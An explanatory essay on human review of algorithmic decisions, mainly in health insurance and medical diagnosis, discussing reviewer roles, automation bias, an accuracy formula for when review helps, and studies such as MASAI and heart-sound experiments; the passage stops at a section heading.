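# Human review of algorithmic decisions: what it is for and whom it protects

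## What human review is and whose interests it touches

Human review of an algorithmic decision means that a person checks, approves or can reverse what a computer system recommends or decides about someone. Hospitals, insurers, lenders, welfare agencies, courts and employers use algorithms, from simple scoring rules to machine learning, to sort cases. Many laws and professional rules require a person somewhere in the process. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) cites a collection of more than forty policies that prescribe human oversight of the algorithms governments use. In medicine, according to BMJ Future Health (2026), the US Food and Drug Administration, the European Union and the World Health Organization all recommend that clinicians review and approve an AI system's output before anyone acts on it.

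A request for a medical scan illustrates whose interests human review affects. According to ProPublica, the requests that American health insurers have refused include a heart scan for a truck driver who felt short of breath. Insurers often require prior authorization, meaning that they pay only if the doctor gets approval beforehand, and they often hire outside firms to review the requests. The largest, EviCore, belongs to the insurer Cigna and serves plans that cover about 100 million people. Reporters for ProPublica and the Capitol Forum found that EviCore uses an AI-backed algorithm that it can adjust to produce more refusals. Suppose, going beyond what they reported, that software of this kind recommends refusing the driver's scan, and that a doctor employed by the firm has to sign the refusal before it goes out.

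The driver is the affected person, meaning the person the decision is about. A refusal would be an adverse decision because it would deny him something he wants. He has an interest in a correct answer, and perhaps in getting it from a human being. In the focus groups behind *Patient apprehensions about the use of artificial intelligence in healthcare*, participants said that their clinicians should protect them from the mistakes of healthcare AI, and most felt strongly that an algorithm should not act alone in a clinic. But review takes time, and the driver also has an interest in speed, especially if the software would have approved the scan.

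Third parties are everyone else the decision can help or harm. If the breathlessness comes from heart disease and the driver blacks out at the wheel, the missed scan can lead to injuries to people in other cars. Third parties can also gain from a refusal, since other patients may be waiting for the same scanner and other policyholders' premiums pay for scans that find nothing.

The firm is the deployer, the organisation that uses the algorithm to make decisions. It wants decisions that are cheap, quick and defensible in court. It may also profit from refusals, as ProPublica reports of this industry. The firm hires the doctor, sets her workload and chooses what she sees on her screen.

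The reviewer checks the algorithm's output, can accept or change it, and has a salary and a licence to protect. Managed Healthcare Executive (2026) reports that too little case law exists to tell who will be liable when a clinician makes an error by following an AI agent, but that physicians remain accountable to their state licensing boards. In a hospital, the reviewer is often the patient's own doctor, who probably shares more of the patient's interests than a doctor whose employer earns money by controlling spending does.

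### In the loop, on the loop, in command

The doctor must sign each refusal, so she is a human in the loop, meaning a person who has to act on each case before the decision takes effect. If the firm let the software send out refusals by itself while she watched the results and could step in, she would be a human on the loop. A human in command controls the overall use of the system, including whether and when to use it. A medical director who rules that no algorithm will handle cardiac requests is in command. People are off the loop when nobody reviews the outputs or watches the process. Crootof and colleagues give the example of an employer whose software reads CVs and analyses video interviews, then rejects applicants without anyone looking.

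Definitions of "human in the loop" vary. The European Commission's 2019 ethics guidelines, as quoted in Kramer Levin's *European Commission issues ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI*, define it as "the capability for human intervention in every decision cycle of the system". The law firm adds that in many cases this is impossible or not necessarily desirable. The definition also doesn't require anyone to act on every case, so a deployer could claim to meet it even if nobody ever intervened. Crootof and colleagues use a broader definition that includes anyone involved in a single, particular decision made with an algorithm, even someone who can change nothing. They deliberately define it this broadly because laws regularly put people into the loop without making sure that they can do the job.

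Meaningful review is review by someone with the competence, information, time and authority to reach a different result. Colorado's law on facial recognition by public agencies requires only that the reviewer have training and the authority to alter the decision. *Preventive governance for patient‐centred medical AI* asks that clinicians have enough information and opportunity to understand a decision, to intervene in it, and to alter, suspend or reverse its consequences. A reviewer's departure from the algorithm's output is called an override. A reviewer with full power to override may still seldom do so because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny. *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Medicine* describes it as a tendency to rely too heavily on computers' observations and analysis at the expense of people's.

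Whether a human is in the loop also depends on which steps the loop includes. Insurers, including Cigna, maintain that AI never denies care. In TechTarget's *Payers say AI doesn't deny care. The truth is more complex*, Stacie Sutter, who works for a company that manages billing for healthcare providers, calls this technically true but points out that the software determines which requests a clinician sees. The doctor in the example signs the refusals, but the software alone picks out the requests that need a signature.

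Human review can come before a decision takes effect. WVXU's *Ohio Medicare patients now need approval for certain procedures* (2026) describes a federal pilot in which AI systems run by private companies screen requests for about a dozen outpatient procedures under Medicare, the US public insurance for older people. Officials say that human doctors make the final decisions.

A review can also come after the decision is made. Article 22(3) of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to this kind of human intervention when a decision is solely automated, meaning that no human had a meaningful part in it. According to *A health-conformant reading of the GDPR’s right*, the intervention should probably come at the final stage, where a person can confirm or change the automated result. If a person took part earlier, the decision would no longer be solely automated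 and the article would not apply. A deployer can therefore avoid the article by adding a person to the process, so it matters whether that person's part is meaningful.

Review before a decision takes effect burdens different people than review afterwards. Review beforehand delays everyone whose case needs a signature, and doctors in Ohio told WVXU that even short delays can matter to patients. Review afterwards spares people who accept the machine's answer from waiting, but anyone who disagrees has to know that they can object, make the objection, and live with the decision in the meantime, even if it does harm that a later review cannot undo. A challenge by the affected person, with reasons and a reply, is called contestation. WVXU reports that patient advocates worry some older people will take a denial as final and never appeal.

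### Nine reasons to have a person there

Crootof and colleagues complain that policymakers who require human involvement rarely say what the human is for. They list nine possible roles, grouped by function, though the roles overlap and they do not present the list as complete. Each role also serves someone's interests, and often the main beneficiary is not the person affected by the decision.

| Role | Example | Whom it mainly serves |
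|---|---|---|
| Corrective | A case officer checks a fraud flag before the agency takes money from a claimant's wages | The affected person, and third parties whom the error would hurt |
| Resilience | A pilot takes the controls when the autopilot sends the plane into a dive | Everyone who depends on the system, including third parties |
| Justificatory | An official explains to a prisoner why the board refused parole | The affected person; also the deployer, whose decision becomes easier to accept |
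| Dignitary | A judge, and not only a risk score, considers a defendant's sentence | The affected person |
| Accountability | A physician has the final say over a treatment that software recommends, and answers for it | The affected person and third parties, if the physician has real control; otherwise the deployer |
| Stand-in | A clinician ticks an approval box so that a hospital can point to a safeguard | The deployer or the regulator |
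| Friction | A person must approve each trade, which slows down high-speed trading | Third parties |
| "Warm body" | A union secures a rule that keeps a driver in an automated truck | The reviewer |
| Interface | A tax adviser enters a client's details into specialised software and explains the result | The affected person; also the deployer, who saves the cost of a better interface |

The corrective role covers more than plain mistakes. An output can be right for most people but wrong for a particular person. Crootof and colleagues describe a program that estimates the risk of a treatment on the assumption that blood transfusions are available. A doctor who knows that a patient is a Jehovah's Witness and will not accept a transfusion can adjust the estimate. An output can also fit the data well but reproduce a prejudice in it, and lawmakers may hope that a reviewer will notice.

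The dignitary role is harder to define. On a strong version, a human decision-maker shows respect simply by being human. On a weaker version, which Crootof and colleagues find more acceptable, the human matters because she can listen, take account of circumstances and give reasons. *AI is now deciding who gets healthcare in 6 US states* (Knowles, 2026) reports the case of Keith Magnuson, an 83-year-old in Seattle who was refused a steroid injection for his back three times under Medicare. He then learned that AI had made the decision, and remembers thinking, "It's not even another person at the other end?" If doctors do make the final decisions in that pilot, as officials in Ohio say, a doctor may have handled his file without his knowing it. A hidden reviewer can correct an error, but she probably cannot give anyone the sense of having dealt with a person.

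What a reviewer needs depends on her role. To correct errors, she must be able to change the result. To justify a decision, she needs to understand how the machine reached it but doesn't need the power to change it. If she is there only to take the blame, her presence may be enough. A reviewer's signature on the driver's refusal could therefore satisfy a rule requiring "human review" without protecting him in any way he would recognise. Rawan Abulibdeh and colleagues, in a *Lancet* viewpoint summarised in HIFA's *Who's really in the loop?* (2026), argue that human oversight of AI in healthcare now works more as "symbolic reassurance" than as protection.

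One reason for keeping a human in the loop can also disguise another. Professionals have an interest in keeping their work, and they can easily present it as a concern about errors. Sometimes the two coincide. But Crootof and colleagues point out that if doctors stay in the loop and injure more patients as a result, patients are being harmed to protect doctors' jobs. They want lawmakers to state such aims openly, partly because an honest concern about errors might have a different remedy, such as a higher standard for the algorithm itself.

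### The trouble with adding a person to fix a machine

Engineers have long drawn up lists of what "men are better at" and what "machines are better at", or MABA-MABA for short. Machines do well at repetitive tasks, and people at reading unusual situations. Crootof and colleagues describe a "MABA-MABA trap", in which a lawmaker sees a weakness in the machine and adds a person with the matching strength, expecting the combination to have the virtues of both. The lawmaker may be right about the weakness and the strength, but is wrong to assume that the virtues simply add up, because people and machines affect how each other work and together create errors that neither would make alone.

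Human intervention can fail when people lack the time or information to act well. Self-driving software follows a motorway well but copes badly with strange debris. People are good at improvising, so a rule might hand control to the driver when debris appears. But the driver has been sitting idle and now has only a moment to grasp the situation. US regulators identified sixteen crashes in which Tesla's software gave up control less than one second before impact. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, staff took steps that uncovered the reactor core, but calling this human error leaves out most of what happened. The staff were responding to mechanical failures, faulty instruments showed a valve as closed when it was open, and no gauge showed whether water still covered the core.

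The same thing could happen to the truck driver. The algorithm lacks information about what he does for a living and what his doctor heard in the consulting room, which a human doctor could find out. But suppose the firm gives her two minutes, a summary written by the software, and a screen with the word "refuse" at the top. She then lacks most of the same information, and automation bias makes her more likely to accept the software's answer. The driver gets the same refusal with a doctor's name under it, which may make him less inclined to contest it. How often reviewers catch errors is a separate, empirical question.

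Crootof and colleagues recommend that lawmakers say which role they want the human to play, consider the setting, and regulate the whole system of people, software and organisation. They do not conclude that humans should leave the loop. Price has since gone further on medicine, arguing that current oversight relies too much on individual clinicians to review each AI recommendation, according to The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* (2026). His argument conflicts with the advice of the three health and regulatory bodies that BMJ Future Health lists.

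### What the affected person can give up

Suppose the driver would rather have the software's answer today than wait a week for a doctor to look at it. Whether he can tell the firm to skip the review depends on whom the review is owed to. The deployer owes some protections to the affected person, who can complain if they are missing. He may also be able to waive them, which means making an informed choice to give them up, much as a patient's consent permits a surgeon to do what would otherwise be an assault. The deployer owes other duties to third parties or the public, and the affected person cannot waive those, just as one passenger cannot excuse an airline from inspecting its engines.

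A single review can protect both the person being assessed and other people. A doctor who rechecks the driver's heart protects him from a wrong refusal and also protects other road users. If the driver waives the review, their safety is still a reason to do it. In child protection, a parent might gladly skip a second look at a reassuring risk score, but that review is meant to protect the child. Later patients also benefit when the deployer learns from reviewers' overrides where its algorithm goes wrong, so other people can have some interest in catching even an error that would hurt only the driver.

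The roles divide roughly by whose interests they protect. The dignitary and justificatory roles protect the affected person's own interests, so he seems to be the right one to decide whether he wants that protection. Resilience and friction mostly protect other people. Correction can protect him or others, depending on who would suffer from the error. The affected person can waive only part of accountability, since a patient may promise not to sue but cannot release a physician from her licensing board's rules.

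Medical law already makes a distinction of this sort. *Ethical and legal considerations influencing human involvement* explains that patients in Britain may refuse treatment for any reason, including distrust of AI, because the right protects their own bodies. Professionals have discretion over how a laboratory processes patients' samples and which tests it runs, and part of their job is to oversee how the National Health Service spends its shared money. *Ethical and legal considerations* finds it less clear whether a patient could refuse to let AI analyse a tissue slide.

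The wording of a rule gives some indication of whom it protects. Under the GDPR, the affected person has to invoke the right to human intervention, so they can forgo it by staying silent. A rule that a clinician must approve every output leaves out the patient's wishes, perhaps because others need the protection or because nobody thought to ask. *Ethical–Regulatory Guidelines for AI in Palliative Care Rehabilitation* (Oliveira, Nunes and colleagues, 2026) analyses nine international documents on AI governance and treats human oversight and patient autonomy as separate domains. The domains come from the team's own earlier guidelines, so the nine documents are weak evidence for the separation. The separation is still sensible, because a clinician can oversee an algorithm carefully and never find out what the patient wants.

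Even where a protection belongs to the affected person alone, a deployer or lawmaker may refuse to let him give it up because they think he will regret it. This is paternalism, which means limiting a person's choice for his own good. *Ethics of AI in Medicine* distinguishes soft paternalism, where the person lacks the capacity or information to judge his own interest, from hard paternalism, where he is competent and informed but is overruled anyway. If the driver doesn't know how often the software is wrong, requiring the review for his sake is soft paternalism, and telling him may be a better remedy. If he knows and still prefers a quick answer, requiring it is hard paternalism, and whether that can ever be justified here is disputed. Requiring the review to protect other people on the road is not paternalism, and the driver's competence and knowledge are no argument against it.

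## Review as a check on errors

A reviewer who can correct an algorithm's mistakes can also overrule it when it is right. Review makes decisions more accurate only if she corrects more wrong outputs than she spoils correct ones. Suppose the algorithm errs in a share e of cases, and the reviewer corrects a share c of its errors and spoils a share s of its correct outputs. The decisions that end up right are the correct outputs she leaves alone plus the errors she corrects:

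accuracy with review = (1 − e)(1 − s) + e·c

The algorithm alone has an accuracy of 1 − e, so review helps only if e·c exceeds (1 − e)·s.

In a hypothetical set of 1,000 requests for scans like the truck driver's, a reviewer corrects 40% of the algorithm's errors and changes 5% of its correct outputs to wrong ones.

| Algorithm's error rate | Errors corrected | Correct outputs spoiled | Accuracy without review | Accuracy with review |
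|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 80 of 200 | 40 of 800 | 80% | 84% |
| 10% | 40 of 100 | 45 of 900 | 90% | 89.5% |
| 2% | 8 of 20 | 49 of 980 | 98% | 93.9% |

A reviewer who catches 40% of the algorithm's errors and spoils 5% of its correct outputs has no net effect on accuracy when the algorithm errs in one case out of nine. In general, this threshold is s/(s + c), where s is the share of correct outputs she spoils and c is the share of errors she catches. If the supplier improves the software beyond that point, her review starts to lower accuracy, even though she does her job as well as before. To improve accuracy at an error rate of 2%, she would have to spoil fewer than 1% of the correct outputs while still catching 40% of the errors. A law that requires review of every case can therefore become harmful after a few software updates, even if it was sensible when legislators passed it.

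In practice c and s probably change with e. A reviewer who seldom sees the machine fail may come to trust it more, and so spoil fewer correct outputs but miss more errors. The formula also assumes that there are only two possible answers, so overriding a wrong one always gives the right one. But a doctor choosing among many diagnoses can replace one wrong diagnosis with another. Finally, the formula counts all errors equally, although a wrongly refused scan and a wrongly approved one harm different people. A deployer that cares more about one kind of error can give it more weight.

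The number of overrides alone is a poor measure of whether review is helping. In the table, the reviewer overrides the algorithm 120 times when she is improving the results and 85 times when she is making them slightly worse. But a very low number does limit how many errors review can correct. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* describes RisCanvi, a system in Catalonia that predicts whether prisoners will reoffend. Staff see its assessment before they validate or modify it, and they agree with it 96.8% of the time, although only 18% of the prisoners it flags go on to reoffend. Even if every override were correct, review could not lower the system's error rate by more than 3.2 percentage points.

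According to *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2022), British and EU data protection guidance says that an algorithm's decisions should count as solely automated if reviewers agree with it too often. A reviewer could pass that test by overriding the algorithm at random, which would make the decisions worse.

### Physicians and a failing algorithm

*Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026) examines what physicians do when an algorithm gradually breaks down. The researchers asked 48 physicians to classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal with the help of an AI system. They described the system as 96% accurate in validation, but had set its recommendations by hand. The AI was right about nine of the first ten sounds, six of the next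 ten, five of the third ten and none of the last ten. The researchers also paired each of the last ten sounds with a picture of a different recording, as a further clue that something was wrong.

The physicians' accuracy with the AI fell from 81.5% in the first block to 58.3% in the last. In the first block they did worse than the AI, which was 90% accurate. In the other three blocks they did better than the AI, so they were catching some of its errors, but worse than physicians who judged without it.

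These figures give rough estimates of c and s. Every output in the last block was wrong, so the physicians' 58% accuracy there is the share of errors they corrected. Their accuracy in the first block was 81.5%, so even if they missed every error, they must have spoiled about 9% of the correct outputs. If they corrected 58% of the errors there too, they spoiled about 16%. With rates of 58% and 16%, physicians would improve on the AI only if it erred in more than about a fifth of cases.

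Few of them realised that the system was failing. Afterwards, only six of the 48 mentioned a decline in its reliability unprompted, and only 18 did when the researchers asked directly about changes. A physician who overrides one wrong answer without suspecting the system in general has no reason to warn the hospital, so the next physician gets the same faulty advice.

The experiment was harder than ordinary practice because the physicians had no patient in front of them and the AI went from nearly perfect to useless within 40 cases. It was also easier in some ways, since nobody interrupted them and they could replay each sound as often as they liked. More than a third were final-year medical students, though experience made no difference to the results. All of them completed the blocks in the same order, so tiredness may account for part of the decline.

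Other experiments on automation bias find that reviewers miss many errors, but the share varies widely. *Augmenting Medical Diagnosis Decisions* (2020) cites earlier work in which experienced physicians reading mammograms failed to overrule wrong computer advice in 33% to 48% of cases, which puts c between 52% and 67%. *Can Physicians Still Verify AI?* (Ashoo, 2026) describes a study in which junior clinicians read medical information written by the language model GPT-4o. They detected only 15.8% of its hallucinations (false statements the model made up), and they did no better when the clinical stakes were higher.

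Part of the reason may be that checking takes so much work. A physician can look at a mammogram again in moments, but Ashoo points out that checking a written recommendation means confirming that the sources exist and contain the claims attributed to them, that the interpretation is correct, and that the conclusion follows and suits the patient. Doing all of this takes most of the work the software was meant to save.

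The evidence on whether training helps reviewers catch errors is discouraging. Ashoo also reports a randomised trial among physicians who had completed 20 hours of training in AI literacy. Those who received error-prone advice from a language model were 76% accurate, compared with 90% in the control group.

Reviewers can also do worst on the errors that matter most. *Putting a human in the loop* (Sele and Chugunova, 2024) describes an experiment in which 292 people in Switzerland, mostly students, predicted how American high-school students had ranked in a maths test. Participants saw a short profile of each student and chose whether to receive an estimate from a statistical model or from another person. The researchers picked almost identical estimates and told participants that both sources were equally accurate, with an average error of 15 to 20 percentiles. One group had to submit the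 estimate unchanged, while the other could adjust it.

Participants who had to submit the model's estimate unchanged chose to use the model 66% of the time. Allowing human oversight, in the form of an option to adjust the estimate, raised this by 7 percentage points and made participants more confident in their predictions. But their adjustments made the predictions less accurate. They were less likely to adjust the estimates with the largest errors, and tended to make smaller changes when they did.

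The participants were amateurs who saw only the nine facts about each student that the model used, and nobody told them during the experiment how accurate their predictions were. In Oxford Law Blogs' *Putting a Human in the Loop*, Sele and Chugunova accept that the balance will differ between settings, depending on how reliable the software is, how expert the reviewer is, and whether she can access and understand the information behind a recommendation.

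### Judging before seeing the machine's answer

If reviewers defer because they see the machine's answer first, a natural remedy is to have them record their own judgement before seeing it. Psychologists call such measures cognitive forcing, because they make people think through a case before they can rely on a recommendation. Recording a judgement first should also alert reviewers to errors, since a reviewer who has written "abnormal" and then sees that the machine's answer is "normal" knows that one of the two is wrong.

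Schlicker and colleagues tested this remedy in the heart-sound experiment. Half of the physicians saw the AI's recommendation before classifying the sound. The other half classified it first, then saw the recommendation and could revise their answer. Judging first did not improve accuracy overall. In the last block, where the AI was always wrong, the physicians who had judged first were right 52.1% of the time, compared with 64.6% for those who had seen the recommendation first, the opposite of what the researchers expected.

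The physicians who judged first did not become significantly less accurate at hearing murmurs from block to block, as measured before they saw the AI's answer, so some of them must have had the right answer and then given it up. Their confidence in their own first judgements did fall, sooner than their trust in the AI. Schlicker and colleagues suggest, tentatively, that physicians who keep disagreeing with a supposedly 96% accurate AI begin to doubt themselves instead of the AI. If so, a first judgement protects the patient only if the physician is willing to keep it after seeing the AI disagree.

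A trial with a better AI also found no clear advantage in having clinicians form their own opinion before consulting it. *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, by Everett, Bunning and colleagues, compared clinicians who consulted a customised chatbot first with clinicians who consulted it after forming their own opinion. The chatbot could set the clinician's reasoning beside its own and criticise both. In the trial's preprint, *From Tool to Teammate*, clinicians who used the AI first scored 9.9 percentage points higher than those with conventional resources, and clinicians who used it second scored 6.8 points higher. The difference between the two orders could be due to chance.

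Neither experiment rules out that the order sometimes matters. Green had listed cognitive forcing as a promising idea, citing earlier experiments in which it improved joint decisions. Schlicker and colleagues add that it may help doctors keep diagnostic skills that would otherwise fade, though consultations would take longer. But a hospital cannot assume that requiring doctors to judge first will make their review effective.

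Another way to use a reader's independent judgement is never to let the reader revise it. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes ScreenTrustCAD, a study in which two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's result. If the AI's risk score exceeded a threshold, the case went to a consensus conference even if neither radiologist had marked it. The AI's result could not lead a radiologist to drop a suspicion before the conference.

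### Clinicians with AI, clinicians alone and AI alone

Whether pooled results favour human review depends on the comparison. Hindustan Times' *AI is neither poison nor panacea for doctors* reports an analysis of 52 studies in which help from AI raised clinicians' performance by seven percentage points. But only a minority of the human-AI teams did better than both the clinicians and the AI on their own, and some did worse.

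*Diagnostic accuracy of artificial intelligence-assisted radiology assessment of cancer* pooled 23 studies and found a similar gain over unaided clinicians in cancer imaging. With AI, clinicians' sensitivity (the share of cancers they found) rose from 66% to 79%, and their specificity (the share of healthy cases they cleared) rose from 82% to 87%. The overall difference in accuracy, however, was not statistically significant.

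A hospital deciding whether to give its radiologists an AI system needs to compare how they perform with and without it. That comparison does not show patients whether the radiologist's check makes the AI safer, because that depends on how well the AI would have done alone. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 140 studies, found 67 diagnostic studies that compared clinicians with and without AI, but only 36 of these also reported how the AI performed by itself.

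A well-known meta-analysis covered experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023 in medicine and other fields. Neuroscience News' *When Human-AI Teams Thrive and When They Don't* reports that people working with AI did better on average than people alone, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The medical reference service epocrates reports that, across 106 experiments, working together improved the results when people were better than the model and worsened them when the model was better.

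We would expect this from the formula. A person who is better than the machine at a task will probably also be better at telling when it has gone wrong, while a person who is worse will often disagree with it when it is right. Deployers usually adopt algorithms because they expect them to outperform their staff, which means many reviewers are worse at the task than the machine they are checking.

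Reviewers' prior beliefs lower the results too, as deference does. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes physicians who dismiss accurate suggestions in favour of their first impressions and accept wrong ones that fit what they already believe. The same physician can then have a low c and a high s. Experience may not prevent this, since epocrates reports that aversion to algorithmic advice is strongest among highly expert decision-makers.

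*Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) re-analysed all 74 studies in the original meta-analysis and criticises its pessimistic average. It argues that most of the studies gave participants little chance to learn, for instance because nobody told them the right answer after each case. People are unlikely to get better at overriding an algorithm if they never find out which of their overrides were mistaken. This is a reasonable objection to the laboratory studies, but many real reviewers lack such feedback too. A lender, for example, never learns whether an applicant it refused would have repaid the loan.

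Newer, more realistic experiments have not settled whether human review reduces errors. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, physicians with AI help did not perform significantly better or worse than the AI alone, but the estimate was so imprecise that either could have been much better.

### Reading more where the risk is higher

Reviewers need not spend the same effort on every case. The MASAI trial in Sweden, the first randomised trial of AI in a breast screening programme, used the algorithm's risk score to decide how many radiologists read each mammogram. In the standard arrangement, two radiologists read every mammogram. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* explains that in the AI arm, one radiologist read examinations the software scored from 1 to 9, and two read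 those with the top score of 10. The radiologists could also see the software's findings. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that about 90% of examinations went to a single reader.

The trial randomised 105,915 women. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI arm and 5.0 with standard reading. Radiologists' reading workload fell by 44.2%, with no significant increase in false positives.

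Finding more cancers is not always a benefit, because some would never have caused harm. The number of interval cancers, which come to light between screening rounds, is a better test of whether screening misses dangerous cancers. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* summarises the 2026 results, in which the AI arm had 12% fewer interval cancers. That difference was not statistically significant, but the researchers designed the trial to show that AI-supported reading was no worse, and the result is reassuring on that question. Sensitivity was significantly higher in the AI arm, and specificity was 98.5% in both arms.

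A second reader is most useful at the top of the scale, partly because most women with the top score are healthy. Roughly 100 women in 1,000 get a score of 10, but screening finds only six or seven cancers in the whole 1,000. If the software recalled every woman with a 10, it would frighten many of them for nothing, so radiologists have many false alarms to correct. Among women with low scores, cancer is rare and a second reader would mostly confirm that nothing is wrong.

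When risk scores determine how much review a case gets, a score that is wrongly low also reduces the checking. *Performance across different versions* found that, on mammograms from Norway, the software version used in MASAI gave the top score to 87.1% of screen-detected cancers but only 45.0% of interval cancers. Under MASAI's rule, more than half of the interval cancers would have had only one reader. A newer version gave the top score to 93.5% of screen-detected cancers but did no better on interval cancers. The rule saves work safely only if the remaining reader looks carefully at images the software scores as low risk.

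MASAI also doesn't show that radiologists improve on the software, because no group of women had their mammograms read by software alone. ScreenTrustCAD comes closer because it also assessed AI alone. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that AI with one radiologist found 1.04 times as many cancers as two radiologists did, and AI alone found 0.98 times as many. The radiologist may have helped find more cancers, but the margins of error overlap.

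### Green's objection to oversight policies

Green examined whether lawmakers have good reason to expect reviewers to catch errors. He collected 41 documents that prescribe human oversight of government algorithms. Twenty-three were laws or bills, eight were official guidance, and ten concerned risk scores in criminal justice and child welfare. Twenty of the documents restrict decisions that are "solely" automated, fourteen emphasise that officials keep their discretion, and seven require that human involvement be "meaningful".

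He argues that none of these approaches reliably protects people. Restrictions on solely automated decisions do not cover most of the controversial systems, since a human already makes the final decision in criminal justice and child welfare. Elsewhere, an agency can avoid the restrictions by adding a person who approves the algorithm's decisions without real scrutiny.

Discretion does not help if people use it badly. London police testing live facial recognition judged its matches correct at three times the actual rate. American judges often depart from risk scores, but frequently to detain defendants whose scores favored release. They are also often harsher with Black defendants than with white defendants who have the same score.

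Documents that call for meaningful oversight do not define it precisely. They suggest that reviewers should understand the algorithm, consider all the relevant information and have the authority to disagree. Green replies that judges already have that authority. He cites experiments in which explanations made people trust wrong recommendations more, and in which seeing how a model worked made them worse at detecting its errors. Automation bias also persists when people have explicit instructions to verify the machine's output.

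Green also concludes from this that oversight policies legitimise flawed tools. An agency can point to the human reviewer instead of defending the algorithm, and can blame the reviewer afterwards. Critics worry less, although the risk remains. His main example is *State v. Loomis*, a 2016 case about COMPAS, software that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again. The Wisconsin Supreme Court had doubts about the software's accuracy and fairness but allowed judges to consult it as long as they kept their discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence partly because the trial court would have imposed the same one without the score. Green finds this circular, because the score can improve sentences only by changing some of them, and there is no reason to use it if it may not change any.

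The argument about legitimacy is harder to prove than the argument about errors. It requires showing that agencies would have rejected these tools, or bought better ones, if they could not have promised human oversight. Green relies mostly on what agencies, vendors and courts have said in defence of the tools. Sele and Chugunova's experiment offers some support, since people chose the algorithm more often when they could adjust its estimates, but the effect was modest and the participants were not officials. Wider use of an algorithm is bad only if the algorithm is worse than what it replaces.

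The overrides he documents are not necessarily mistakes, since a judge who detains someone with a low score may be weighing something that the score leaves out. The difference in treatment between Black and white defendants with the same score is much harder to excuse.

Green opposes governments letting algorithms decide alone. He proposes that an agency first justify in writing why an algorithm is suitable for the decision at all, with evidence that the planned oversight works. The public should then be able to examine the justification, and the agency could use the algorithm only after winning approval through a democratic process. If officials distrust an algorithm so much that they expect staff to override it regularly, he thinks they should improve it or stop using it.

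That last step seems hasty. In the worked example, review makes an algorithm with a 20% error rate noticeably more accurate, and a better algorithm may not exist. The sensible course depends on whether the reviewers in question can tell errors from correct outputs, and some can.

### When reviewers do add value

Green himself mentions an exception, the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which is used in Pennsylvania. It estimates how likely the authorities are to remove a child from home within two years, and staff use the score to help decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. An evaluation found that staff were able to override many of the tool's errors. One likely reason is that they could compare the score with the report about the child.

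Reviewers are most likely to help when they have information the algorithm lacks, like the doctor in the previous section who knows that a patient will refuse a blood transfusion. Sele and Chugunova's participants had no such information. The doctor who reviews the truck driver's refusal wouldn't have any either if she sees only a summary written by the same software.

People and machines with the same information can complement each other if they make different mistakes. A team led by the Max Planck Institute for Human Development found that combinations of people and AI models made the most accurate open-ended diagnoses, and analytica-world's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* attributes this to their different errors. *Human AI collaboration lifts diagnostic decisions* reports a study in *The Lancet Digital Health* by Lam and colleagues in which physicians'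 input improved AI models' diagnoses of complex cases. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* cautions that these diagnostic results may not carry over directly to practice.

When a human and an algorithm make different mistakes, review helps only if someone can tell whose answer to trust. *CT-Referenced Diagnostic Performance and Complementary Error Patterns of Artificial Intelligence* (Damar and Yaman, 2026) compared an AI system with one emergency physician on the chest X-rays of 920 patients, checking both against CT scans. The two missed partly different things, and combining their findings caught more abnormalities but also raised more false alarms. A rule that acts on any suspicion therefore corrects some errors and introduces others, and whether it is worth using depends on how serious a missed finding is compared with a false alarm.

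Human review tends to improve decisions when the reviewer is at least as good at the task as the machine, has information or habits of judgement that the machine lacks, and can find out later whether she was right. It tends to make them worse when the machine is better at the task and the reviewer has only its output to go on. These conditions come from comparing studies of very different tasks, and nobody has tested them all together. They can help identify where review is worth trying, but its effect still needs to be measured.

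The law has moved some way towards requiring capable reviewers. The EU's AI Act, still a proposal when Green wrote, mandates human oversight of high-risk systems. According to the article *The EU AI Act*, healthcare facilities must designate qualified staff with the authority and technical means to adapt or switch off a system. To counter automation bias, the article also recommends dashboards that explain the AI's outputs, although the experiments Green cites suggest that explanations can make people more likely to trust wrong answers.

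Even when a reviewer has the right qualifications and authority, c and s are still unknown. Nicholson Price, who wrote *Humans in the Loop* with two other lawyers, says in an interview with Michigan Law that hospitals need to monitor how well the human and the AI perform together over time. The Regulatory Review reports that he also wants developers to test medical AI with minimal oversight by clinicians, and experts to audit random samples once it is on the market. Testing the AI without a clinician would measure its accuracy alone, which many studies don't report. Schlicker and colleagues think hospitals and developers are better placed than a hurried physician to notice a system getting worse, because they can follow its results across thousands of patients.

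The firm that handles the truck driver's request could do this without much difficulty by having independent cardiologists decide a random sample of requests without seeing the software's recommendation or the reviewer's decision, and then comparing all three. The cardiologists would make mistakes too, but the comparison would give a fair estimate of how often the software is wrong, how many of its errors the reviewer corrects, and how many of its correct outputs she changes to wrong ones. The firm would have to repeat the exercise whenever it changed the software, since a reviewer who improved the old version's results might worsen the new version's.

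## Review of refusals only: health insurance

In American health insurance, the usual rule is that software may approve a request for treatment by itself, but a qualified person must make or confirm a refusal. Washington State adopted an explicit version in 2026, with no votes against it in either chamber. *Engrossed Second Substitute Senate Bill 5395* (2026) lets insurers use algorithms to "process and approve" prior authorization requests, but not to refuse care on grounds of medical necessity without human review. (A treatment is medically necessary, roughly, if the patient needs it and it suits the condition.) The bill's sponsor, Senator Tina Orwall, argues in Washington Senate Democrats' *Orwall bill to improve prior authorization transparency signed into law* (2026) that only physicians should be able to deny care, because they have taken an oath to do no harm. The law, however, also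 allows other licensed health professionals to refuse requests.

### One request from start to finish

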